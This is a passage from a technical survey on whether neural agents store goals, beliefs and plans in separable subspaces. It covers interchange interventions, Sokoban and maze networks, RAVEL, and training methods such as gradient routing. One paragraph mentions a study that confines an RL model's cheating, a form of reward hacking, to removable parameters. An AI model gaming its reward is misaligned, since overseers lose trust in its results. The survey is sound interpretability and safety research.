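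The device that always moves left can pass as an agent under a rotation, as it could under an unrestricted map. Its first unit holds w and its second stays at 0, but the next layer would switch to "right" if the second unit were more than 0.6 away from 0. We rotate the axes by 45° and call (h₁ + h₂)/√2 the goal and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 the belief. The model of goal, belief and plan predicts "left" when the two are equal, as they are on every normal run, and "right" when they differ. If a swap reverses only one of them, rotating back gives (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the device goes right, as predicted. If swaps reverse both, the device returns to a normal state and goes left, also as predicted. The goal and the belief are perpendicular and pass every swap, even though both encode only w on normal runs.

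### Checks that would expose the false goal

Ablation reveals the false goal in the four-unit device. With the note and reversing units held at their average value of 0, the device still makes the right move in all four situations. In the agent with separate units, holding the goal unit at 0 gives p = 0 every time, and the agent stands still.

The researcher has to remove the whole plane that the two units span. Removing only the learned line turns (1, 0) into (½, −½), which sets the reversing factor to 0 and stops the device, so the false goal would look necessary. Sutter and colleagues avoided this by removing both dimensions of their plane.

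Ablation can also reject a subspace that does hold the goal. In the earlier layer that holds (g, w, g), setting one copy of the goal to 0 halves the average that the next layer uses but leaves its sign unchanged, so an agent that used only the sign would behave normally. If ablating a subspace doesn't change behavior, then the network doesn't need that subspace on the tested inputs, but it may still use it.

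Another check is whether swaps keep activations within their normal range. The reversing unit is 0 on every normal run but 1 or −1 after a successful swap, so this check also detects the false goal. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the second unit is likewise always 0 on normal runs but becomes 2 after a swap.

But parasite features can pass this check, because their steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. Suppose the reversing unit has a real function, and when someone switches the fruits after the device has looked, one alarm sets the unit to 1 and a second sets it to −1. A linear map can then change the note unit from 1 to −1 and the reversing unit from 0 to −1. Both values are normal, and the combination occurs whenever the second alarm sounds during an instruction to fetch the pear. Sutter and colleagues point out that in real models, too, a swapped state may be one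 that the network normally reaches from different inputs. Removing only the note unit would still show that nothing depends on it, with or without the alarms.

A simpler check is to swap the whole region that supposedly holds the goal. In the four-unit device, copying both the note unit and the reversing unit from the source leaves the reversing unit at 0. The move doesn't change, and the score falls from 16 to 8. The same test gave −8% in GPT-2's MLP layer.

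In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which is linear, the sum is exact. Swapping along the spurious line changes the output by +4, swapping along the line perpendicular to it in the plane of the first two units changes it by −4, and swapping the third unit changes it by +4, for a total of +4.

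On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to its usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they changed the objective in fourteen models to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the learned effect at the last state before the output came close to that target. So if a "goal" subspace controls an agent more strongly than the agent's entire state does, part of its effect probably comes from the search, and the extra strength doesn't show that the goal has been isolated more cleanly.

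## Where goals, world models and plans have been found in trained networks

Researchers have looked for goals, beliefs and plans in several networks that nobody trained to keep them apart. The best evidence is for plans, which researchers have found and edited in a network that plays a puzzle game. Beliefs about different things often lie in nearly separate subspaces, though most of the evidence comes from networks that aren't agents. Goals are harder to locate, and what researchers call a goal is sometimes only a belief about where something is. Most of this research was done to answer other questions, so applying it to the requirement for separate subspaces is largely an inference.

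### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small walled board. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Three studies examine a type of recurrent network that learns the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the board changes. The network runs all three of its layers three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of units laid out like the board, so each layer has 32 numbers for every square.

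Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained linear probes to predict the network's future moves from its activations. When they changed the activations so that the box-movement probe predicted a different push, the network's moves changed too. They regard this as conclusive evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it. They found much less evidence of search inside the network, because they could not find several plans stored at once or anything that compared the plans' values.

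Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, measured how locally the network stores its plan. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. A probe that read only the activations at that square did almost as well as one that also read those at the eight squares around it. Probes did about equally well in all three layers.

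They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route, added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route, and added a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
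| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Editing any one layer was usually enough to redirect the agent, so the plan is not confined to a single layer. The evidence for boxes is much stronger in the third layer than in the first, where random vectors of similar size succeeded almost a third of the time.

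Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that one can read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 *path channels*. Of these, 20 track where boxes will move, 10 track where the agent will move, and 29 combine several directions. If a box is three squares to the left of its target, for example, a "box right" channel is active at the box's square and at the next two. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

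To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers erased the information the channels carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

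Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the probes' directions. Edits to the box channels produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for the box probe. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, so a probe can find a plan in a different place from where the network uses it.

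The plan therefore has identifiable channels, and the same structure appeared in four more networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained separately. But the plan isn't confined to a small part of the network. The path channels contain about 61% of the units in the hidden state, and the plan for any one level is a pattern spread over the squares of the board.

### The plan's channels also carry walls and values

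The network's world model is partly in its weights. Each layer updates a square using a kernel, a small grid of weights applied to the neighbouring squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend a path by one square in the direction of the move, so they in effect encode where a push will take a box. Some kernels extend paths forwards from the boxes and others extend them backwards from the targets. A plan is complete when the two paths meet.

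The path channels also contain information about walls. A wall produces a negative value there, and the kernels carry this value back along the path, which weakens the path until another can replace it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at some walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold later moves and 48.9% for those that hold earlier ones.

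A single unit in a path channel can thus be positive because the network plans a push there or negative because a wall is in the way. The unit carries both a plan and a belief, much as the number k carries both a goal and a belief, so it would fail a strict requirement that plans and beliefs occupy separate units. Overwriting the unit to change the plan also overwrites the information about the wall, at least until the network receives the board again at the next step.

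The path channels also contain something like the network's objective. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other, so the activations also rate the possible moves. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. The network also outputs an estimate of its total future reward, and they think it probably computes this by counting active squares in the path channels. This fits a 2024 result in which Taufeeque and colleagues recovered the estimate almost perfectly from the average activation of each channel over the board, but less well from individual squares.

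Each step slightly reduces the network's reward in training, and the network usually takes the shorter of two routes. This apparent preference comes from how the planner works, so an editor would find no "prefer short routes" unit. The path channels don't record a route's length, but the kernels extend paths a few squares at a time, so a shorter path usually connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this by starting the network with two half-built paths of 13 and 7 squares. When each was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one.

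They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues an objective by internal reasoning. If so, one of the best-understood planning networks keeps its plan and its ratings of moves in the same units.

### Finding a goal or finding where the goal is

Eight other channels in the Sokoban network mainly mark the targets, and some of them also mark boxes or the agent. The network uses at least some of these channels to help stop a path from running past its target. Erasing their memory does little harm, but this doesn't show whether the planner needs them, because the targets are visible on every board and the network can mark them again.

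A target's location is also more like the fruit-seeking agent's belief than its goal. In Sokoban, the goal is always to get every box onto a target, and only the locations change. An interchange intervention can't swap a goal that has only one value, so the target channels are better evidence about the network's beliefs than about its goal.

The maze network raises the same problem. Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that track the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge. The preferred move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more effectively than editing all 11 channels,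 so other parts of the network must track it too. An agent that wanted the cheese and had a false belief about its location would respond to these edits in the same way. The network's choice is between the cheese and the corner, where the cheese always was during training. Mini and colleagues could predict this choice from distances in the maze with 82.4% accuracy, but did not find where the network makes it.

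Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, offers a better test because an agent in it can pursue many goals, such as gathering coal, hunting cows, crafting tools or building bridges. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget a system's search, studies a transformer with about 5 million weights that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the agent's current goal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that read only the agent's observations, because the situation often makes the next sensible goal obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

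The post infers that the agent has no explicit representation of its goals. The results support the narrower conclusion that the activations linearly encode nothing about the goals the researchers tested beyond what the observations already reveal. The probes and the steering could both have missed a non-linear code.

Changing the weights worked better. The researchers gave copies of the agent further training with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then transferred only the most-changed weights to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to score as well as the retrained copy.

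The experiment shows that a small change to these weights is enough to make the agent pursue something new, but not that the old goal was stored in them. It therefore doesn't justify calling them the agent's goal weights. The post suggests that retraining strengthens reflexes tied to particular goals, such as approaching a cow when one is near, and finds no sign of long-range reasoning that could be directed at an arbitrary goal. By the test of the rat in the rearranged maze, that is closer to a set of habits than to a goal. The main measure was the agent's score, which can't be used to tell whether the new weights also changed its beliefs.

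This result doesn't fit neatly into any version of the requirement, because every version divides up activations and the change was to weights. The same difficulty arises for the planner with the Sokoban network's kernels, which are also weights. One could extend the requirement to weights, but a weight usually helps compute many activations, so it would be hard to say which component it belongs to.

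An edit that changes an agent's actions may not have changed its goal. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, replaced a model's internal representations of the future with those from a run that had a different target. It then measured whether the commanded movements shifted towards that target. The replacement changed the robot's actions, but the experiment did not establish that it usefully transferred the goal. The paper adds that the replaced activations may have contained a mixture of information, so the experiment doesn't rule out an influence from the goal either.

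### A language model that reads a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closest to covering all three components. Arghal, Chen and colleagues decoded both a map and a plan from GPT-OSS-20B, which reads a whole grid as text, reasons about it and chooses a move towards a marked goal square. They recorded the model's activations at three tokens just before it began to reason and three just after.

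Arghal and colleagues' map probe receives the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicts whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small non-linear network 75.7%. They take this as a sign that the model stores the map non-linearly.

The design of the linear probe weakens this inference. The probe adds a score from the activations to a score from the coordinates, so a change in the activations shifts the score for "wall" relative to "open" by the same amount on every square. If the probe labels square A a wall and square B open for one grid, it can't label A open and B a wall for another. It would therefore predict walls poorly even if the model had a separate unit for every square. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test, because each probe could use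 its own direction in the activations.

The non-linear probe's map is coarse. The probe finds the goal square in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often labels the squares around it as the goal too. Its best guesses for the agent and the goal are on average less than two steps from their true positions, even on 15 × 15 grids. It is less reliable for walls.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves are best on the decoded grid, and 57.9% of the moves that are wrong on the real grid are right on the decoded one. This suggests that many errors come from a mistaken belief rather than the lack of a goal. But slightly more of the moves, about 87%, are best on the real grid, so the decoded grid can't be everything the model knows about the real one.

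A second decoder predicted the model's plan from activations at the same tokens. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, the decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. It rarely recovered longer plans. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Reasoning had the opposite effect on the map, lowering its accuracy from about 75% to 60%. The model may lose some of its record of the grid as it selects a move. If so, it would represent the map and the next move at partly different times, even if it used the same directions for both. Arghal and colleagues did not measure whether the directions overlap.

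The researchers also tried to show that the model uses what they had decoded. They replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. This affected the model's choice only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the tokens the probes had read had no effect, possibly because later layers can get the grid from the prompt again. The researchers can decode a map and a plan at these tokens, but they have not shown that the model uses them there.

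The goal in this study is again a location. The probe decodes it like any other item on the map, and the model is always instructed to reach it.

### Facts about a city that change together

Language models that aren't acting as agents allow better-controlled tests of whether a method can change one belief without changing others. Huang and colleagues used their RAVEL benchmark to compare several methods on Llama2-7B. The table gives the average of each method's Cause score, which measures whether the intended changes occurred, and its Iso score, which measures whether other attributes stayed the same.

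| What the researchers replaced | Score on new cities, people, etc. | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| A learned set of units | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| A subspace from distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| A subspace from the same search, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

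Replacing the whole activation transfers every attribute at once and still scores about 40%, so the best scores are less impressive than they look. *SAEBench* (2025) later adopted the same test to compare sparse autoencoders, which re-code activations into a large number of features, few of which are active at once.

The third and fifth rows allow a direct comparison of units and subspaces, because Huang and colleagues trained both methods to leave other attributes unchanged. Subspaces did better by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama2-7B's beliefs are therefore easier to separate by subspace than by unit, though neither method separates them fully.

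Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but no supervised method they tried could separate its language from its country or its latitude from its longitude. The model may store language and country separately but infer the language from the edited country. If Paris were in Japan, its residents would probably speak Japanese. This explanation works less well for latitude and longitude, since neither determines the other.

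Separation also depends on the layer. For a city's country, the share of other attributes that stayed the same rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. Someone who tested only an early layer might wrongly conclude that the model never separates these attributes.

### Subspaces that researchers found without labels

The best methods in RAVEL learn from the model's outputs, so they could in principle find parasite features. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) avoid this risk by using only the activations. Their method rotates a layer's axes and divides the new coordinates into blocks. It chooses the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block.

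To see why this might work, suppose an agent has three possible goals, whose directions lie in a horizontal plane, and two beliefs, whose directions lie along a vertical line. Every state combines one goal with one belief. If one block is the plane and the other is the line, the states in each block cluster along a few directions. If a block mixes a horizontal axis with the vertical one, the combinations of goal and belief leave neighbouring states farther apart. The method also merges two blocks when one still contains too much information about the other.

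Huang and Hahn first tested the method on small networks that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. After training, features in the same group had overlapping directions, while those in different groups were perpendicular. The method recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly.

This somewhat supports the conjecture that networks store an agent's goals and beliefs with little overlap because the two are active at the same time. But the toy groups were statistically independent, and an agent's goals and beliefs may not be.

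In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn tested five pieces of information that earlier work had traced through the model, such as the identity of the previous word. They swapped one subspace at a time and measured how unevenly the effects were distributed. A score of 0 means that all subspaces had equal effects, and a score near 1 means that one subspace accounted for almost all of the effect. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation. They consider scores above 0.6 satisfactory, though one of the five scored only 0.50 before they adjusted for the subspaces' sizes.

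Their experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B comes closer to testing causal isolation. The prompt falsely states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asks the model to complete the same sentence. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training. It copies about 60% of the time in such cases. The researchers then swapped in activations from prompts with an invented name, which gave the model nothing to recall. Swapping one subspace of 256 dimensions made the model copy every time. When they instead used prompts that disrupted only the copying, swapping this subspace had no effect. A second subspace, of 64 dimensions, affected only the copying.

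Each source of belief therefore has its own subspace, which can be disturbed without disturbing the other. The method forces the subspaces to be at right angles, so that arrangement is not a finding. Huang and Hahn also caution that the model's detailed circuits are unknown and that some of the smaller subspaces have no clear meaning.

### Independent beliefs in nearly perpendicular subspaces

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) asked when a network should give each belief its own subspace. They did not impose right angles between the subspaces in advance. Suppose an observer is unsure how two hidden coins have landed. If the beliefs about the coins are independent, two numbers are enough, such as a 0.7 chance of heads for the first and 0.4 for the second. If they aren't, the observer needs three numbers, because there are four combinations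 and their probabilities add up to 1.

The number of dimensions a network saves by tracking things separately grows quickly with the number of things. Shai and colleagues generated data from five hidden processes and trained small transformers to predict the next token. Each token combined the outputs of all five processes, and nothing in the data revealed that there were five. Each process takes two numbers to track, so a network that tracks them separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks every combination needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

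After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, close to the prediction for separate tracking. The subspaces for the five processes had 14 dimensions in total but together spanned only 12, so some overlap remained. They had overlapped heavily before training. Larger transformers, with room for all 242 dimensions, behaved similarly.

The researchers then made separate tracking less accurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer who doesn't know which tokens are random can no longer update each belief independently, because evidence that a token is genuine affects the beliefs about all five processes. The transformers still began with about ten dimensions, but with enough noise they later used more, which improved their predictions. Other kinds of recurrent network showed the same tendency less clearly.

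These experiments are the best evidence that ordinary training can produce separate subspaces without being designed to. However, they used small models and artificial data, and all five processes are things to have beliefs about. A goal that varied independently of an agent's beliefs might get its own subspace for the same reason, but this wasn't tested. The evidence is also geometric, so it shows where the information is but not that editing one belief would leave the others unchanged.

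### How the components compare

None of these studies tests whether a goal, a belief and a planner are all separate. Arghal and colleagues decode the goal's location, a map and a plan from one model, but they don't compare the subspaces. Taufeeque and colleagues explain much more of how their network plans, but its goal never changes. A full test would need an agent that pursues different goals on the same board. Researchers would then swap each component in turn and check that the other two changed only as the causal model predicts.

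The table leaves out the version of the requirement that allows any re-coding, which almost every network meets.

| Component | Does it have its own units? | Does it have its own subspace? | Does it have its own layer? | Can one change it without disturbing the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Unclear. The maze and Sokoban networks have channels for the location of the cheese or the targets, but these are arguably beliefs. | Linear probes found none in the Craftax agent. | Unclear. The Sokoban network's target channels are in all three layers. | Untested. A few transplanted weights redirect the Craftax agent, but nobody checked its beliefs. |
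| Belief | Not entirely. In the Sokoban network, walls affect the same units as the plan. | Often separate from other beliefs in language models and small transformers. Nobody has compared it with goals or plans. | No. Facts about a city are present in many layers of Llama2-7B. | Partly, for some pairs of beliefs in language models. |
| Planner | Not entirely. The Sokoban network's path channels hold the plan, but also reflect walls and the value of moves. | Linear directions control the Sokoban plan. Nobody has measured their overlap with goals or beliefs. | No. The Sokoban plan is in all three layers. | Untested. Edits change the plan, but nobody checked whether the beliefs stay the same. |

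## Training networks to keep the components apart

Nobody trained the Sokoban, maze or Craftax networks to keep their goals, beliefs and plans apart, and none clearly does. Researchers can try to impose the separation, either through training or by building an agent out of separate modules. Success would show that separated agents are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. Researchers developed most of the methods below for other purposes, so it is an inference that they apply to goals, beliefs and planners.

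### Training on the swaps

Interchange interventions can train a network as well as test it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this interchange intervention training. To apply it to the fruit-seeking agent, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Decide in advance where each variable should go, for example the goal in the first unit and the belief in the second.
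2. Carry out an interchange intervention on one of the chosen units, and note the move that the causal model predicts.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network's move after the swap comes closer to the prediction. The adjustment reaches the weights that processed the source as well as those that processed the base.
4. Repeat with new inputs, alongside ordinary training on the task.

This method trains the weights to fit a fixed map, whereas distributed alignment search adjusts the map and keeps the weights fixed. Fixing the map in advance prevents an observer from picking a convenient one afterwards. If the loss reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. Because each swap replaces only one variable, this guarantee does not cover taking the goal from one source and the belief from another.

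A network that computes "A and B" is a minimal example of the method. Its first hidden unit holds 0.45A + 0.05B, its second holds 0.05A + 0.5B, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1. It gets all four inputs right. But if the base is "false, true" and the source is "true, false", copying the first unit's value from the source to the base gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The causal model outputs "true", because A and B are now both true. The network matches the causal model on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, or 81.25%, and a single training update raises this to 100%.

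That update increases the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 but leaves the small ones at 0.05. The first unit's value therefore still changes slightly with B, and anyone who reads it precisely enough can recover both A and B. Swaps now work as if each unit held one variable, even though each still contains some information about the other variable.

The method can improve performance. In one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks, the input shows four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three the network must name. The training set leaves certain digits out of certain positions, and the test set includes them there. After ordinary training, a network scored 0% on the test set and 20.6% on swaps. After interchange intervention training, it scored 93.9% on the test set and 94.9% on swaps.

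Much of that gain may have come from the extra examples rather than from the separation. Simply exchanging quarters of the input images during training gave 90.9% and 92.0%. The training also depended on swaps between different positions in the square. Without them, the network got only 0.09% of the test right. It worked only when each digit's variable was directly above that digit's quarter of the image, in an early layer where the architecture already keeps the quarters apart.

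Another of their tasks is closer to what an agent does. The network receives a grid and a command that describes a target by size, colour and shape, and it outputs the actions that lead to the target. The researchers assigned each of the three properties its own block of 25 units in the part that processes the command. They assigned the vertical and horizontal distances to the target a block of 50 units each in the part that produces the actions. The description of the target is something like a goal, while the distances combine the goal with the state of the grid. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that exactly matched the correct one, on normal runs and after swaps.

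| What is new in the test | Normal runs, ordinary training | Normal runs, swap training | Swaps, ordinary training | Swaps, swap training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations with colour | 56.0 | 74.1 | 44.3 | 70.6 |
| Combinations with size | 41.7 | 65.7 | 35.6 | 65.2 |
| Direction of travel | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Length of the route | 5.7 | 10.2 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

The imposed structure carries over to new descriptions of the target but hardly at all to new kinds of route. If the target's description counts as the goal, the training made the goal moderately easy to replace in familiar surroundings but left the planning part unable to handle much that was new.

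### Units outside the chosen places

Interchange intervention training never swaps the units that the researcher did not assign to a variable, so those units can also help compute the output. Suppose the fruit-seeking agent has two spare units, c and d, which each hold an early copy of the move, and the next layer computes p = g × w + 2(c − d). The spare units cancel on every normal run and whenever someone swaps the goal or the belief, so all of those swaps succeed. But copying c alone from a source run with the opposite move reverses the agent's move.

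Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, close this gap with a strict variant that also swaps components outside the chosen places, one at a time, and penalises the network if its answer changes. They used it to build small transformers with known internal algorithms, as test cases for interpretability methods. Each step of the algorithm gets its own attention head or MLP layer. They trained the 16 main models until, on held-out inputs, every swap of a chosen component gave the predicted output and no swap of any other component changed the output. With the plain method, several components outside the chosen places had large effects on the output.

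The separation is less complete when researchers set a component to zero instead of swapping it, because components outside the chosen places then affect the output. This may be partly because the strict penalty lets those components contribute a constant, which zeroing removes but swapping doesn't change. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but they acknowledge that the intended circuits may not fully describe these models.

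In another model, trained on a simplified version of the indirect-object task, each step of the algorithm has its own layer. None of the other networks comes closer to meeting the layer version of the requirement, at least in terms of what each layer writes.

Accuracy did not suffer, and most models took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. The larger drawback is that a researcher must first write down the algorithm each model uses to perform its one task. An agent trained this way would need a causal model that predicts all its choices, since the penalty stops anything outside the chosen places from helping. People can write such a model for apples and pears, but usually not for an agent that does something useful.

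### Sending updates to chosen parameters

Gradient routing does not need a causal model. When a network trains on an example, backpropagation computes a gradient, which is used to update each weight. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues block parts of this gradient depending on the example, so that chosen data updates only chosen regions of the network. The blocking does not alter the forward pass, in which the network computes its output.

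Their simplest experiment compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They sent the updates for 0 to 4 to one half of the code and those for 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that favours small codes. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same image every time. This check is more demanding than a swap because it tests for any trace of the wrong digits, not just for an effect on the output. The failure on 0 to 4 was not guaranteed, since a code trained only on one set of digits normally retains enough information to redraw the other.

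Separation was less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues sent the updates for 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's prediction loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They got the larger increase on biology that they wanted only after briefly training the model on web text to repair it. After they then retrained it on two of the biology texts, its loss on biology was still 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 for web text.

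Later versions of the method leak less. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on English and Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish updates only the parameters set aside for Spanish, while unlabelled Spanish text updates the whole network. With 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, the model without its Spanish parameters did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, so about 0.7% had leaked into the other parameters. In the largest bilingual model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. For a model trained on Wikipedia, keeping separate parameters for biology was equivalent to wasting 5–6% of the computing spent on everything else.

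Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each of several subjects a removable module. They measure performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On children's stories, the shared part scored 0.94 and topics whose module was present scored 0.95. One topic whose module was absent scored 0.61, about as low as in a model that had never seen such stories. A setting lets a subject's data update the shared weights some of the time, 30% in this experiment. Raising this share makes the model better at the subject but weakens the separation. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

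Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to reinforcement learning in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They confine cheating to an added set of parameters. Removing those parameters eliminates nearly all of the cheating while keeping most of what the model learned about the intended task.

These methods separate one subject or behaviour from another. Separating a goal from a belief is a different problem, because it is hard to find data that teaches only one of them. When an agent walks to an apple and gets a reward, the episode teaches it to want apples, to recognise them and to navigate. If a researcher sends the whole episode to one region of the network, all three end up there.

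Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent has one expert network for the diamond and another for the ghost, and a third network sets the mix of the two. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, they sent the training update to the matching expert. Even when they could see this for only 5% of squares, the diamond expert alone did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much information. This is the clearest case of goals that researchers have put in separate parts of an agent and can switch on and off.

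But each expert receives the entire grid, and has to find its own square and work out how to get there. The goals are in separate experts, but each expert also contains the beliefs and navigation that serve its goal, so nobody could take the diamond expert's goal and use it with the ghost expert's planner.

Routing also separates parameters, whereas the requirement defined earlier concerns activations. In Roland and colleagues' design, a layer sums the outputs of its active modules, so two modules that share no weights can still write along the same direction, where their contributions cannot be told apart.

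### Making connections expensive

Another family of methods penalizes connections and lets the network form groups by itself, without specifying what should go where. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave each unit a position in space and penalized every connection by its strength times its length, so a connection of strength 2 and length 3 adds 6 to the penalty. On small tasks with independent parts, the units for each part tended to end up together. Satvik Golechha and colleagues later divided the units into groups and rewarded networks for keeping their connections within them. They measured this by the share of the total squared weight that lies within groups. With k equal groups, the share is around 1/k if the network has no such structure and 1 if the groups don't interact at all.

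In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. One of the resulting circuits predicts whether a Python string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit in it detects quotation marks and another records their type. For a range of simple tasks, the circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction loss. However, a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability.

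Training a network to use few connections does not necessarily separate a goal from a belief, and can even favour merging them. Suppose the fruit-seeking agent receives g and w as inputs. If each input has its own unit, the agent needs four connections, one from each input to its unit and one from each unit to the plan. If a single unit encodes both as k = 2g + w, the agent needs only three, two from the inputs to the unit and one from the unit to the plan. A penalty on the number of connections therefore favours the merged coding, which fails nearly every version of the requirement.

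In simulated evolution, such a penalty can have the opposite effect. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina. Networks selected only for accuracy mixed the processing of the two halves, while those also selected for having few connections developed a separate part for each half. Most of the processing for one half doesn't depend on the other, so links between the parts are wasteful. The fruit-seeking agent, however, needs no separate processing for its goal and combines it with the belief immediately.

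Changing goals can also produce separate parts, without a penalty on connections. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that networks evolved separate parts on a similar retina task when the goal kept switching between "a pattern on both sides" and "a pattern on either side". When the goal stayed the same, the evolved networks were not modular. Both goals require checking each side for a pattern and differ only in how to combine the results, so a network with a part for each side can adapt by changing very little.

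An agent that pursues many goals in one world is in a similar position, because its knowledge of the world stays useful when the goal changes. The Sokoban network's goal never changed, so keeping its ratings of moves separate from its plan would not have brought this benefit. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the evolved modules each handled half of an image, and neither handled a goal.

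### Agents assembled from modules

Engineers can also write the separation into the design. Several systems from 2026 control simulated robots from camera images, using a learned world model to predict what each action would lead to. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM-WM*, prediction, comparison with the goal and the search for actions are three different operations:

- *Prediction.* The network describes the present by a configuration, such as positions and joint angles, plus 128 further numbers that capture things like speed and contact. It predicts how both change after an action.
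- *Comparison.* The goal arrives as an image. The network converts it into a configuration and measures its distance from the predicted one, ignoring the 128 other numbers.
- *Search.* A fixed procedure tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that should end nearest the goal, samples new sequences around them, and repeats.

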